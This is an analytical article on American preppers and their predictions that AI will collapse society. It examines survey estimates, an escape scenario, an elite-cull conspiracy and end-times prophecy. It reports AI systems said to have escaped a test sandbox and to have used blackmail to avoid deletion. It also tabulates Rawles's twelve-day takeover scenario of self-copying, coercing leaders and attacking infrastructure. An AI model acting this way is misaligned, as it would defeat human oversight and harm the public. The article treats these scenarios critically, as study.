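# Preppers and the "Aipocalypse": predictions that AI will trigger the collapse of society

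## Who preppers are and what they mean by collapse

Preppers are people who store supplies and learn skills to get through a disaster lasting weeks, months or longer with little outside help. Prepping is mainly American, though Europe has preppers too. Over the decades, they have prepared for nuclear war, economic ruin, pandemics and the loss of the electrical grid. Since about 2023, many have also said that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring society down. The joke word "Aipocalypse" (also spelled AIpocalypse or AI-pocalypse) has become a loose label for any catastrophe that people blame on AI.

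Predictions of an "Aipocalypse" differ a great deal. One prepper expects AI systems to escape human control, another expects a cyberattack followed by a blackout of many months, and others expect mass unemployment, tyranny or the biblical end times. Each prediction has a trigger and a collapse that follows from it.

### Prepping and ordinary readiness

Many governments advise everyone to keep a few days of water and food at home, along with cash and a source of light. Britain and the European Union urge households to hold three days of supplies. Families who follow this advice are practicing household readiness and aren't necessarily preppers.

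Michael Mills, a British criminologist who has studied preppers for more than a decade, draws the line by time. He told Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*, that prepping typically means getting ready for disasters that last weeks or months, sometimes longer. (Walker, writing for Axios, placed him at the University of Kent. Seventeen days later Lotz (2026), in *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*, also for Axios, placed him at Greenwich. Greenwich is current: the University of Greenwich lists him as a senior lecturer and Kent as a former employer.)

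According to *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns* (Mills, 2018), preppers worry about wars and terrorist attacks as well as local storms, and they plan for a period when the government may not come to help. They therefore prepare to meet their own basic needs for food, water, shelter, security, and medicine. Some plan to leave home for a remote place ("bugging out"), while others plan to stay and secure the house ("bugging in").

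Chris Ellis, a US Army colonel with a doctorate from Cornell, uses a looser definition. *With Another Nasty Election Looming, Prepping Goes Mainstream* (Tuccille, 2024) quotes him defining prepping as readying oneself or one's family with supplies, tools and skills for a future natural or man-made hazard, "often severe". A Florida household with a good hurricane kit would count as preppers under this definition but not under Mills's, so estimates of the number of preppers depend heavily on which definition is used.

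"Survivalist" is the older word, from the Cold War, and it suggests someone who means to live independently after society breaks down, often at a remote retreat. Many people treat the two words as synonyms. *“Doomsday Preppers” — or “Survivalists” — Prepare for the Worst*, an article in The New American, the magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society, calls "doomsday prepper" a more recent and more ominous name for the same thing. The emphasis still differs, since many preppers live in suburbs and don't intend to leave.

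### What preppers expect to happen

Strictly speaking, collapse is a lasting failure of the systems that supply food, power, money and order. A four-day blackout doesn't qualify, even if it harms many people. Preppers use the word more loosely, and most of them may mean something milder than outsiders assume.

The best evidence comes from Mills's fieldwork. Between March and November 2014 he interviewed 39 preppers in 18 states, often staying with a family for three or four days, looking over their supplies and helping with chores. His interviewees doubted that they would see a disaster at all, and ten of them compared their supplies to an insurance policy. If a disaster did come, they thought it would pass. A man he calls Ray said that most things "will get repaired to a reasonable extent within a few months". The few scholars who had already written about preppers had described almost the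 opposite, people certain that civilization was about to end for good.

The preppers' supplies were consistent with what they said. Floyd, in rural Georgia, had food for 90 to 180 days. Stacey, in east Texas, had enough for a few weeks to a couple of months. Apart from one married couple, none of them had a bunker or wanted one.

Mills found his interviewees through appeals on prepping websites, and people who are sure the end is near may have been less willing to host a British academic. He calls his own generalizations tentative. Some preppers do expect the end. *'Resilient Citizens' Empowers Americans to Embrace Preparedness* (Ellis, 2025) describes five types of prepper, two of which look toward an apocalypse. The "Noahs" have bunkers to ride out a nuclear exchange or the loss of the grid, and the "Faithful" hope to save their souls at the End of Days. The other three types focus on homesteading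 and food, on guns, or on community. Ellis says that people often blend the types.

Most preppers have stocked up for events like a cyberattack that shuts down the power for two months, but not for a permanent takeover by AI. A prepper who comes to expect such a takeover has different expectations from the people Mills met.

### How many Americans prepare

Nobody knows how many preppers there are. Mills pointed out in 2018 that there is no register of them, and the estimates he could find ranged from three to five million Americans. Most news stories now cite a figure of 20 million, which can be traced to its source but does not measure quite what the stories suggest.

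The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has surveyed American households about disasters every year since 2013. Its *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024) is based on web responses from 7,604 people in February and March 2023. Of these, 51 percent believed they were prepared for a disaster, and 57 percent had taken at least three of twelve basic steps to prepare their households in the previous year. The steps included assembling or updating supplies (48 percent), making a plan (37 percent), signing up for alerts (36 percent) and saving for a rainy day (32 percent).

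Ellis took a different answer from the same series of surveys. FEMA used to ask people how long they could live at home without publicly provided water, power or transportation, and he classed everyone who said 31 days or more as a "resilient citizen". In Ellis, in *Prepper demographics updated with 2020 FEMA survey data*, a 2022 post for the prepping website The Prepared, he announced that the country had passed 20 million preppers. His counts, with the 2023 figure from his 2025 article, run like this:

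| Survey year | What put a person over the line | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 31 days or more at home without public water, power or transport | under 10 million |
| 2020 | the same | 14.9 million |
| 2021 | more than a month without power, and more than a month without running water | about 21.5 million |
| 2023 | a month or more without public water, power or transport, as Ellis describes it | over 20 million |

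The title of the 2022 post attributes "over 20M" to the 2020 survey, but the 2020 count is 14.9 million. Only the 2021 count reaches 20 million, and FEMA had rewritten the question in between. Respondents now chose from ranges such as "more than three months", separately for power and water, instead of giving a number of days. Ellis counted the people who chose more than a month for both, and acknowledged that he was assuming they were the same kind of people as before.

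The survey question changed between 2020 and 2021, partway through the well-known doubling in the share of resilient citizens. FEMA's own figures fell between those two years: the share of adults who felt prepared dropped from 51 to 44 percent, and the share who had taken three or more steps to prepare dropped from 68 to 59 percent. Perhaps the pandemic pushed a minority to prepare much harder while everyone else relaxed, but the new wording probably explains a good part of the jump in resilient citizens. The rise from 2017 to 2020 is better evidence because the question stayed the same. In those years the share went from about 4 percent to nearly 6 percent. With roughly 5,000 respondents a year, the 2020 figure rests on about 300 people's own estimates of how long their supplies would last.

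Later accounts have used the number even more loosely. The Week's *Ready for the apocalypse* did explain that Ellis counts people who could get by for 30 days. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality*, however, wrongly reported a FEMA estimate that 20 million Americans classed themselves as preppers. The respondents described their supplies, and Ellis applied the label. The Firearm Blog's *"Resilient Citizens" Cuts Through the Prepper Noise* cites 23 million, from Ellis's 2025 book. The prepper site TruePrepper gives its own estimate of 24.5 million, but warns that readiness figures overestimate the movement because being a prepper depends on what people call themselves.

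According to the surveys, about one in twelve American adults say they could last a month at home without public power or water. That fits the summary of FEMA's next survey in the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, which says few people could manage more than two weeks. Some of the one in twelve would not consider themselves preppers, such as a rancher with a well, a generator and a full freezer. The figure also excludes some keen preppers, such as one with three weeks of food in a small apartment.

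### A wider group than the stereotype

Ellis's resilient citizens only partly fit the stereotype of preppers as white, rural, conservative men. In his data for 2017 to 2020, two-thirds of them lived in urban areas, compared with 80 percent of everyone else, so rural people were still more likely to qualify. Average readiness was highest in Montana and lowest in Washington, DC. The resilient citizens' average age in 2020 was 52.6. Once he controlled for income, education and place, race made a difference of two percent at most. In an earlier paper, which Tuccille quotes, he found that political party made no substantial difference either.

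People who have spent time with organized preppers describe a narrower crowd. The anthropologist Chad Huddleston, in SAPIENS's *The End of the World as We Know It*, found mostly white men between 25 and 45, well educated and employed, many of them programmers and web developers. Mills told Walker that the movement has historically leaned right, and that fears rose under Presidents Obama and Biden and eased for some after Donald Trump's victory in 2016. These accounts can all be true, because Ellis counted anyone with a month of supplies, while Huddleston and Mills met people who had joined clubs or forums or went to conventions.

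Prepping is also attracting a wider range of people. Reuters, which Tuccille cites, attributed much of the growth since 2017 to minorities and people left of center, who had become less secure because of Trump's election, the pandemic, extreme weather and the unrest of 2020. The Week describes a left-wing prepper newsletter, *When/If*, and a survival instructor in upstate New York whose clients now include Democrats who, he says, used to make fun of his school.

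Preppers also differ over religion. The Faithful see collapse as part of a biblical sequence of events, while Ray, in Mills's study, made a point of saying that he was not waiting for the rapture. *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster* (Sinclair, Campbell and Browne, 2019) found that European preppers regard their American counterparts as "political, religious, weaponised and misogynistic" and pride themselves on common sense. American preppers' interest in guns may not set them apart from other Americans, though. In SAPIENS's *For Preppers, the Apocalypse Is Just Another Disaster*, an anthropologist who trained with mostly Midwestern preppers saw nothing that distinguished their interest in firearms from American gun culture in general.

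Preppers also differ in wealth. Costco sells a 150-serving bucket of freeze-dried and dehydrated food for $100. Fortitude Ranch, a chain of rural compounds, charges from about $2,000 for a share of a bunk room to $41,000, plus annual dues. Apartments in a converted missile silo in Kansas start at $1.2 million. FEMA found in 2023 that 41 percent of socioeconomically disadvantaged people had assembled or updated supplies in the past year, compared with 50 percent of everyone else.

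### What each period feared, and how AI joined the list

In the 1950s, Americans feared a Soviet nuclear attack. The federal government built no public bunkers but encouraged families to build their own fallout shelters, and companies profited from supplying them, according to a history on a Grinnell College site. Ellis, drawing on formerly top-secret papers from the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations, argues that official civil defense was well meant but backfired, leaving more than fifty years of scorn for people who prepare. Survivalists of the 1970s and 1980s feared economic breakdown as well as nuclear war, and looked to remote retreats for safety.

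After the Y2K computer bug, the movement went online and "prepper" gradually became the common term. Six American Red Cross volunteers founded Zombie Squad in 2003 to interest younger people in disaster skills, and people used its online forum to ask about everything from self-sufficient living to firearms. Many of Mills's interviewees said they started prepping after watching New Orleans on television during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when, one woman said, "a light came on". The 2008 financial crisis and Obama's election that year brought in more people. In *Forget 'Obamageddon', 'Prepping' is now part of mainstream US politics and culture* (2019), Mills acknowledged that hostility to Obama played a part but put more weight on a general culture of fear. National Geographic's series *Doomsday Preppers*, which ran from 2011 to 2014, led the public to picture preppers as extremists in bunkers.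 Meanwhile, prepping was becoming an ordinary market, and Mills counted 46 survival expos in the United States between March 2014 and May 2015.

The fears his interviewees listed that year included terrorism, foreign wars, infectious disease, damage to the power grid, natural disasters and economic collapse, but not AI. Without any prompting, 32 of the 39 brought up both of the big disaster stories of the moment, the Ebola virus and the militant group ISIS. This suggests that preppers take many of their threats from the same headlines as everyone else, and keep preparing as the particular threats change.

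In 2019 Sinclair and colleagues already listed "potentially malevolent machine intelligence" among the anxieties of the age, but this was their own list, and the European preppers they interviewed were often more concerned about power cuts and lost pensions. In November 2026 Mills named "emerging technologies" among preppers' usual worries, alongside terrorism, climate disasters and geopolitical threats. Lotz reported that fear of AI-led cyberattacks was helping to drive that autumn's rush to stock up. Teri Brown, a 47-year-old in the Denver suburbs who had recently bought two 55-gallon water tanks, told public radio that she feared a grid failure and was also deeply concerned about AI and political unrest (KJZZ, *Being a prepper once came with a stigma*, 2026). Her kind of worry is probably the most common, in which AI is one danger among older ones, with no detailed account of how it would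 cause a collapse.

The detailed stories involve two kinds of AI: agents and superintelligence. An AI agent carries out a task by itself over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Once someone gives it a goal, an agent can open web pages, write and run programs, send messages, check the results and try again without supervision. Agents are already in wide use. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, including planning, persuasion and science, and nobody has built one. People who predict AI cyberattacks and job losses need to assume only agents or something slightly better, while those who predict that AI will seize control of the world usually need to assume superintelligence.

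Preppers now hear these ideas mostly through video and podcasts. Krystal Christensen, who posts as CharminglyFrugal and DoomsDayQueen, has more than 400,000 followers and subscribers and spends about five hours a day coaching beginners, mainly on what to buy and how much. Prominent prepper commentators on AI include James Wesley Rawles, a former US Army intelligence officer and Christian novelist who founded SurvivalBlog in 2005 and writes for people who want a rural retreat. Another is Mike Adams, who runs Natural News, a website of alternative medicine and conspiracy theories, and sells supplements and storable food to its readers. The hosts of the *Casual Preppers* podcast also discuss AI and other ways the world might end, in a joking style meant for people who wouldn't call themselves survivalists.

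## The "Aipocalypse" story: accident, plot or prophecy

Preppers didn't invent the word "Aipocalypse", and the best-known prepper writers on AI don't use it. The earliest example in the *AI-pocalypse* entry of Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, comes from a video-game forum on 5 May 2012. The poster wrote that many films and series have "something of an A.I.pocalypse", but that a "human agenda" usually turns out to be behind it. That December a commenter on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, used the word in a thread about what might end the world on 21 December 2012, a date popularly linked to the Maya calendar. The commenter supposed a 5 percent chance of superhuman AI within ten years and an 80 percent chance that it would end badly, or 4 percent overall. Three weeks later the philosopher John Danaher used the word for a world in which superhuman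 machines enslave people, exterminate them or do something equally horrible.

### What people mean by the word

The term has since come to mean more than extinction. Rosamond (2026), in *another AI question*, asked a New York computing mailing list what "AI apocalypse" meant to its members, since some people meant a collapse in Nvidia's share price and others meant the singularity. Journalists often mean lost jobs. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), for instance, weighs signs of an "AI jobs apocalypse" against an unemployment rate of about 4.1 percent.

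Publishers have their own version, in which AI ruins the web. Google now answers many searches with an AI summary, so fewer people click through to the sites that supply the information. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cites estimates that CNN's web traffic fell about 30 percent in a year and that traffic to Business Insider and HuffPost fell around 40 percent. Columbia Journalism Review called the same decline a "traffic apocalypse". A related word, "slopocalypse", refers to a flood of low-quality AI content. Popik's *Slopocalypse (slop + apocalypse)* cites a use on X from November 2024.

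The word is also still used in its catastrophic sense. The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026), a September news report, covers bioweapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. A search for "Aipocalypse" therefore returns forecasts of human extinction alongside complaints about search engines.

The meaning of "apocalypse" has also changed. In Greek it meant an uncovering or revelation, and for early Christians the revelation was partly good news, because a new world would follow the suffering. For a 2024 article in The Conversation, two scholars searched three leading American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 for "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic". Excluding pieces on religion and entertainment, they found 9,380 articles that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was almost absent through 2015, but 2023 was the first year it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war did.

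Some preppers took up the subject earlier, and they use different words for it. Rawles writes that SurvivalBlog has warned about AI since 2014. His 2023 post *Skynet May Soon Not Be Fiction* borrowed the name of the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. His 2026 posts on the blog used "AI takeover" in the spring, in *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, and "The Singularity" in the summer, in *AI*. Mike Adams of Natural News prefers "extermination". "Aipocalypse" appears in none of these pieces. Two writers can't represent a whole movement, and jokier preppers may well use the word on podcasts, but outsiders seem to use it more than preppers do.

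### The shape of the story

Scholars of religion have noticed that people talk about AI in the language of the end times. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, first saw this in the early 2000s. He told the Associated Press (*AI Apocalypse?*, 2025) that it reminded him of early Christianity with God taken out and "cosmic science laws" put in. His 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* is mainly about optimists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hope to escape their mortal bodies by merging with machines. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the darker side and treats apocalyptic talk about AI as an expression of anxiety about what humans are and what will become of them.

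The most detailed account of the plot is Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Thelot describes six stages that he finds in most millenarian scenarios (stories in which a violent upheaval clears the way for a perfect age) and fits them to AI. The table compares these stages with one prepper text, Rawles's warning of spring 2026, and one secular text, *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story with two endings, in 2025. Foster's *Automating Humanity's Doom* sums up the endings as an AI takeover with human extinction, and extreme power in the hands of a very few people.

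| Stage in Thelot's account | Rawles, spring 2026 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | An "age of deception and betrayal" with lying media | No fallen world, only companies racing to build better AI |
| Prophecy | An AI may break out within months, so readers should move and stock up now | A dated forecast, with a later note that nobody knows the exact year |
| Tribulation | Blackmail, looted banks and attacks on infrastructure, over twelve days | A race between American and Chinese developers, with espionage |
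| Climax, with humanity's survival at stake | Submission to the AI | Extinction, in one ending |
| Rescue | None, apart from prayer and a remote farm | People keep control, in the other ending |
| Utopia | A false one, with "world peace" under the AI | A doubtful one, since a few people hold the power |

Neither text fits all six stages. Rawles has the corrupt world, the prophecy and the tribulation, but his scenario ends where a believer would expect the rescue. *AI 2027* fits the middle stages best. Thelot finds all six stages in AI partly by combining the views of two groups who disagree. The imperfect bodies and the paradise come from Kurzweil and other optimists, while the danger of extinction comes from pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default. Someone can believe in the danger without believing in the paradise. The physicist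 Max Tegmark, for example, has campaigned for a pause in AI development because he thinks the danger is real, but he told the Associated Press that the scientific case for Kurzweil's merger with machines is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

The likeness is closer on the question of who survives, which is not in the table. In Thelot's scheme, tribulation usually leaves only the worthy alive. Rawles names a fully wired apartment in a big city as the worst place to be and an off-grid farm with spring water as the best. Adams goes further, calling people who depend on city services the "easily killed" and singling out the urban professional who has never grown a tomato. Preparedness decides who survives in these accounts, as faith or virtue does in the religious version, and readers are either prepared already or can become so by buying supplies such as a water filter.

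Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, because a prediction's story form can help explain why people repeat it but not whether it will come true. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. His speech has the warning, the tribulation and the reckoning. Bombers later attacked London, Dresden and Tokyo, among other cities, but civilization survived. Baldwin correctly foresaw the bombing but overestimated its scale, and nobody could have told which part was right by comparing his speech with the Book of Revelation.

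Baldwin's speech comes from *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 Palladium essay by Ben Landau-Taylor. He is scornful of most predictions that technology will end the world, but insists that each deserves a hearing on its technical merits. He also rejects the comparison with millenarian belief, because millenarians expect Christ to bring a permanent utopia, while modern pessimists expect technology to bring destruction. He most distrusts the jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". That suspicion is more useful than Thelot's because a reader can check it against the text. Rawles, for example, has evidence that AI systems sometimes misbehave in tests, but he calls his estimate that one might break out "within months" a fear and gives no calculation for it.

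### Accident: the machine escapes its makers

Prepper writing mixes three explanations of why AI would bring society down, often in the same post. In the one closest to AI research, the disaster is an accident. A company builds a system that can outwit its makers, the system pursues a goal they didn't mean to give it, and people fail to stop it after it escapes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is an AI told to make paperclips, which uses up the earth's resources, including people, because nobody told it when to stop. The general argument is that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so it could harm people without hating them. Adams has picked up the idea, telling his readers that the machines "do not hate you" but calculate that people use resources the machines could use.

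An AI wouldn't need to be conscious to cause a collapse, but preppers tend to make consciousness part of the argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its ability, as one that outdoes people at every intellectual activity, and he thought it would be the last invention humans would ever need to make. Rawles puts the Singularity at the moment when an AI becomes "fully self-aware" and exceeds human control, and he expects self-awareness to bring a desire for self-preservation. His version is harder to test, because there is no agreed way to detect self-awareness in a machine, whereas researchers can measure whether a system can copy itself to another computer. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) warns against treating the opacity of AI models as a sign that they are conscious or have a strategy of their own.

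Some of Rawles's evidence bears on the premises. He cites a test system, from a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, that got out of its enclosure and began mining cryptocurrency, and AI systems that have come up with blackmail to avoid deletion. These cases support the claim that an AI can do things its makers never asked for. They are much weaker evidence that nobody could stop it, since in each case people noticed and wrote about it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. One feared route is nuclear war. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia hozza el a világvégét?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, relays a 2025 judgment by RAND Corporation researchers that AI could not "currently" bring about a launch because of the safeguards in command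 systems, but adds that this could change if AI enters the decision-making chain.

Both judgments are about present systems, so they don't refute the longer-term fear. An AI that survived for weeks on outside computers while its developer tried to shut it down would be strong evidence for the accident story. The story would be less plausible if several more generations of much more capable systems stayed where people put them, even when researchers gave them good opportunities to leave.

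### Plot: elites use AI to control or kill

In *How to Survive the AI Human Extermination Agenda* (July 2026), Mike Adams, writing as healthranger, claimed that "globalist elites" are preparing the infrastructure for "mass culling". He described fuel shortages as deliberate early signs of a coordinated strategy and accused executives of the investment firm BlackRock of pushing depopulation. A similar story circulates on fringe YouTube channels. In that story, according to breakingfiction's *From term papers to bunkers*, the global elites wait out a catastrophe in luxury bunkers while 75 percent of humanity dies.

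A milder version of the story is about control. In 2023 Rawles recommended an essay by the Montana commentator Brandon Smith whose title calls governance by AI "the ultimate unaccountable tyranny". Rawles summarized Smith's concern as the use of AI in law enforcement. Rawles himself worried that a tyrant could use faked recordings to discredit anyone who disagreed.

A good deal of evidence supports the milder form. Police in China's Xinjiang region have used a computer system that gathers data on residents and flags people for investigation. During the pandemic, some governments tracked people's movements through their phones, and in 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the US government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Thelot, who rejects predictions of doom, lists predictive policing and faulty facial recognition among the present harms of AI. Concentration of power is also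 a mainstream worry, as the second ending of *AI 2027* shows. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who could refuse orders. If AI did those jobs, a small group could keep power with far less cooperation than any past government needed.

For Adams's claim to be true, a group of powerful people would also have to agree to kill most of humanity, keep the agreement secret across rival companies and countries, and have an AI that obeys them. Surveillance is not evidence of such an agreement, because governments that watch their citizens usually want to rule or tax them.

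Adams lists eleven references under his article, and eight of them lead to his own site, Natural News, including those for his claims about the culling, the sabotaged energy supply and BlackRock. One of the few outside works is *A Thousand Brains*, by the neuroscientist and computer designer Jeff Hawkins. Adams cites it to support his claim that machines will inevitably develop goals of their own, but Hawkins argues in it that intelligent machines won't have such drives unless people build them in.

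The plot story also conflicts with the accident story, although Adams tells both in the same article. The plot requires an AI that obeys the elites, whereas an AI that decided for itself that people waste resources would endanger the elites as much as anyone else. The elites might start a cull and then lose control of it, but Adams doesn't argue that. Rawles's summer post has the same problem. It describes companies that can't coordinate at all, because they are so afraid of their competitors that no manager dares to pause, even after an AI has gone rogue. But a few paragraphs later he writes that many of the billionaires behind AI are "truly demon-possessed".

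Real programs of mass killing leave traces. Adams says that elites regard most people as "useless eaters", a phrase the Nazis did use about disabled people, whom they began to murder in 1939. Although that program was secret and the state was a dictatorship, families and clergy found out, and in August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster denounced the killings from the pulpit. A worldwide plan would involve many more people, so evidence such as orders, payments or defectors ought to surface sooner or later. So far Adams has offered shortages, which also have ordinary causes.

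Evidence against the plot is harder to imagine, because both writers have explained it away in advance. Rawles tells his readers that after a takeover the "trusted" news outlets will all repeat that there is no cause for alarm, so a calm news report fits his theory as well as an alarming one does.

### Prophecy: AI and the Antichrist

Near the end of his spring warning, Rawles writes that the Book of Revelation fits "surprisingly well" with the rise of an AI, and he asks his readers to pray about it and study it. He is referring to chapter 13, in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast, the number 666. Many Christians connect the beast with the Antichrist, a deceiver who gains power over the world before Christ returns and defeats him.

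This reading has a large potential audience. In a December 2022 Pew survey cited in The Conversation, 39 percent of American respondents believed they were living in the end times. Pastors have applied it to AI news. In a 2025 prophecy update, Calvary Hanford, a California church, linked both the move away from cash and a newspaper story about a chatbot that blackmailed an engineer to the approaching Tribulation.

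Prophecy seems to have shaped Rawles's scenario as well as his commentary on it. The scenario's last day brings world peace, a global digital currency and the elevation of the AI to something like a god. An AI that had already seized banks and governments would have no obvious use for a new currency or for worshippers, but Revelation describes a beast that people worship and that controls all buying and selling.

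The prophecy version rests on three beliefs: that Revelation describes literal events still to come, that they are close, and that AI is the technology it foretells. No experiment can test the belief in literal prophecy. Many biblical scholars think the author was writing about the Roman Empire of his own day, with 666 as a coded reference to the emperor Nero, but a believer can accept that and still expect a second fulfilment. The claim about AI is easier to check against evidence, and it doesn't look strong. The Appendix (2014) described how the televangelist Pat Robertson and his guest, the privacy campaigner Katherine Albrecht, presented RFID chips, the small radio tags used in shops and payment cards, as a strong candidate for the mark of the beast. Barcodes were an earlier candidate. A passage that can be applied to each new payment technology gives little support for linking it to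 any one of them. A law that barred people from trade unless they accepted a mark on the hand or forehead would be stronger evidence, but no country has one.

Rawles also cites Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, as a Silicon Valley insider who has warned about AI and the Antichrist. But Thiel's warning is nearly the opposite of Rawles's. In four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he argued that a modern Antichrist would win power by talking endlessly about catastrophes, including ones caused by AI, and offering a world government to prevent them. He counted Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to advanced AI, among the people who serve that cause. Rawles thinks AI itself may be the beast, but Thiel sees a greater danger in people who fear AI enough to give up their freedom. A reader made a similar point in a comment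 on the blog of Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir founder, writing that if global government ever comes, it will be because people let fear overwhelm them.

This argument has some historical basis. Landau-Taylor notes that predictions of technological doom have led to calls for world government since the 1930s, when Clement Attlee wanted to put civil aviation under international control because he feared bombers. But none of those campaigns produced a world government, let alone one led by a tyrant. Thiel also has a financial interest in the argument, since rules that slowed AI would cost investors like him money.

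End-times prophecy gives some Christians more reason to stockpile than others. Calvary Hanford teaches that Jesus will remove believers before the Tribulation, and advises them to "get ready, stay ready, & keep looking up". Christians who hold this view have little reason to store food for the Tribulation. Those who expect to live through it have more, and Rawles, who asks his readers to pray for "a place of hiding", sells them a book on choosing a retreat. Finish the Race's *Are We Watching the Antichrist System Form Before Our Eyes?*, a Christian article that touches on AI, includes an offer of a free "Princess Protection Kit" for women just before a section on avoiding fear-based obsession.

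### The claim that AI doom is marketing

Many critics think the talk of catastrophe comes from the AI companies and serves their interests. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) replied that such proclamations are a "tried-and-true way" to build market hype and steer regulation. She added that Coxon had reportedly worked at the company for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. The French outlet Blast argues that a deliberately vague "existential risk" attracts investors, lets the largest firms write the rules, and distracts the public from energy use and threatened jobs. Geraci sees a similar motive behind hopeful predictions. He told the Associated Press that Sam Altman,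 the head of OpenAI, has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is right around the corner.

Marketing does not explain where the fear came from. Danaher and the LessWrong commenter wrote about an "AI-pocalypse" in 2012, three years before OpenAI existed. Companies do have an incentive to promote the fear, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. But Landau-Taylor, who thinks the doom is mostly empty talk, says the influence ran the other way and that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Altman, Elon Musk and others to found the AI labs.

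Company leaders also disagree about the risk. When a reporter from the celebrity site TMZ asked Altman for the odds that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered "very low", according to The BL:UF. An executive using fear as marketing would presumably have given higher odds. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent.

The resignations are even harder to explain as marketing. Andrew Doyle, a British commentator, lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 and warned of extinction. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, declaring that the world was in peril. Origo's *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026) reports that Coxon denied the warnings are a marketing trick and maintained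 that senior researchers sound more cautious in the press than in private. Tenbarge is right to object that Coxon spent only six weeks at one company, which is thin support for a claim about what senior people say in private. But her objection doesn't apply to Hinton, who spent more than a decade at Google.

Dylan Baker, a former Google employee who now works at an institute that studies the harms of AI, thinks the worriers absorbed too much science fiction when they were young and have become detached from reality, but he doesn't accuse them of lying. This is a better criticism than the charge that the warnings are marketing because it addresses the worriers' reasoning, although Baker would still have to show which step of their argument fails. Sumner (2026) argues in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* that even if the leaders of AI companies are liars, their products could still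 cause a worldwide disaster.

The same caution applies to the preppers, who also have things to sell. Adams ends his article on extermination by directing readers to his own shop, HealthRangerStore.com. Rawles ends his warning by advertising a three-year newsletter subscription for $50, though he told readers who didn't want to pay to write down the address.

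## The AI takeover prediction, step by step

Of the three explanations in prepper writing, the accident is the one Rawles has worked out in the most detail. In a spring 2026 warning on SurvivalBlog, he describes a "worst-case" prediction in which an AI escapes from its developers and rules most of the world twelve days later. Because he specifies the order of events, readers can compare each step with what AI systems have done so far.

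### Rawles's twelve days

| Day | What happens | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A self-aware AI escapes from its sandbox, the sealed-off computer where its developers test it | Break out, and have some reason to |
| 2 | It spreads like a virus to servers and "smart" devices around the world | Copy itself and keep running |
| 3 | It gains control of nearly all surveillance systems | Break into well-guarded networks |
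| 4 | It takes over or eliminates most other AI systems | Defeat rival AIs |
| 5 | It wins over selected leaders with bribes, threats and blackmail | Coerce people |
| 6 | It secretly takes over the media, using faked recordings and altered archives | Deceive and coerce people |
| 7 | It loots banks, payment systems and cryptocurrency exchanges | Break in and keep the money |
| 8 | It makes demands of all government and industry leaders, and perhaps of junior staff who can reach physical equipment | Coerce people openly |
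| 9 | It attacks infrastructure in countries that refuse | Disable physical systems |
| 10 | It ruins people who call for resistance, for example by emptying their bank accounts | Find and silence opponents |
| 11 | It wages full cyberwar on countries that still refuse, while obedient countries prosper | Wreck some economies and help run others |
| 12 | "World peace", a global digital currency, and an AI that much of the public may treat as a god | Keep power against all opposition |

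Rawles cautions that his timescale may be wrong by an order of magnitude, but he also says the process could take years, months or only minutes. That range is wider than a factor of ten in either direction, which would give a takeover lasting between about one day and four months. A single year is already 30 times his estimate. The numbered days therefore give only the order of events.

The order of events is also a weakness. The AI works in secret through Day 6 but makes demands of every government on Day 8, before it has attacked any infrastructure. Governments would then know about it while their power, communications and armed forces still worked. Rawles could answer that the AI has compromised enough leaders by then to prevent a response, but the prediction would then depend heavily on the blackmail working.

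The scenario is a coup that ends in submission, and nobody necessarily dies in the twelve days. Rawles's summer post goes further and discusses extinction.

### A slower version and a simpler one

*The Collapse Chronicles* (2025), a *Casual Preppers* podcast episode on AI takeover, starts with AI that writes emails, drives cars and runs homes. The hosts list several possible triggers for a takeover, including a military system that misreads data and launches a strike, an "optimization" of the power or water supply that goes wrong, and a person who releases a self-copying AI program. The result is a digital dictatorship that scores people's behavior and cuts off power, food or transport for anyone who disobeys. The hosts think AI would gain control quietly, perhaps with no clear starting date, and they ask listeners to pick three parts of their lives that depend on AI or automation and arrange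 a manual backup for each.

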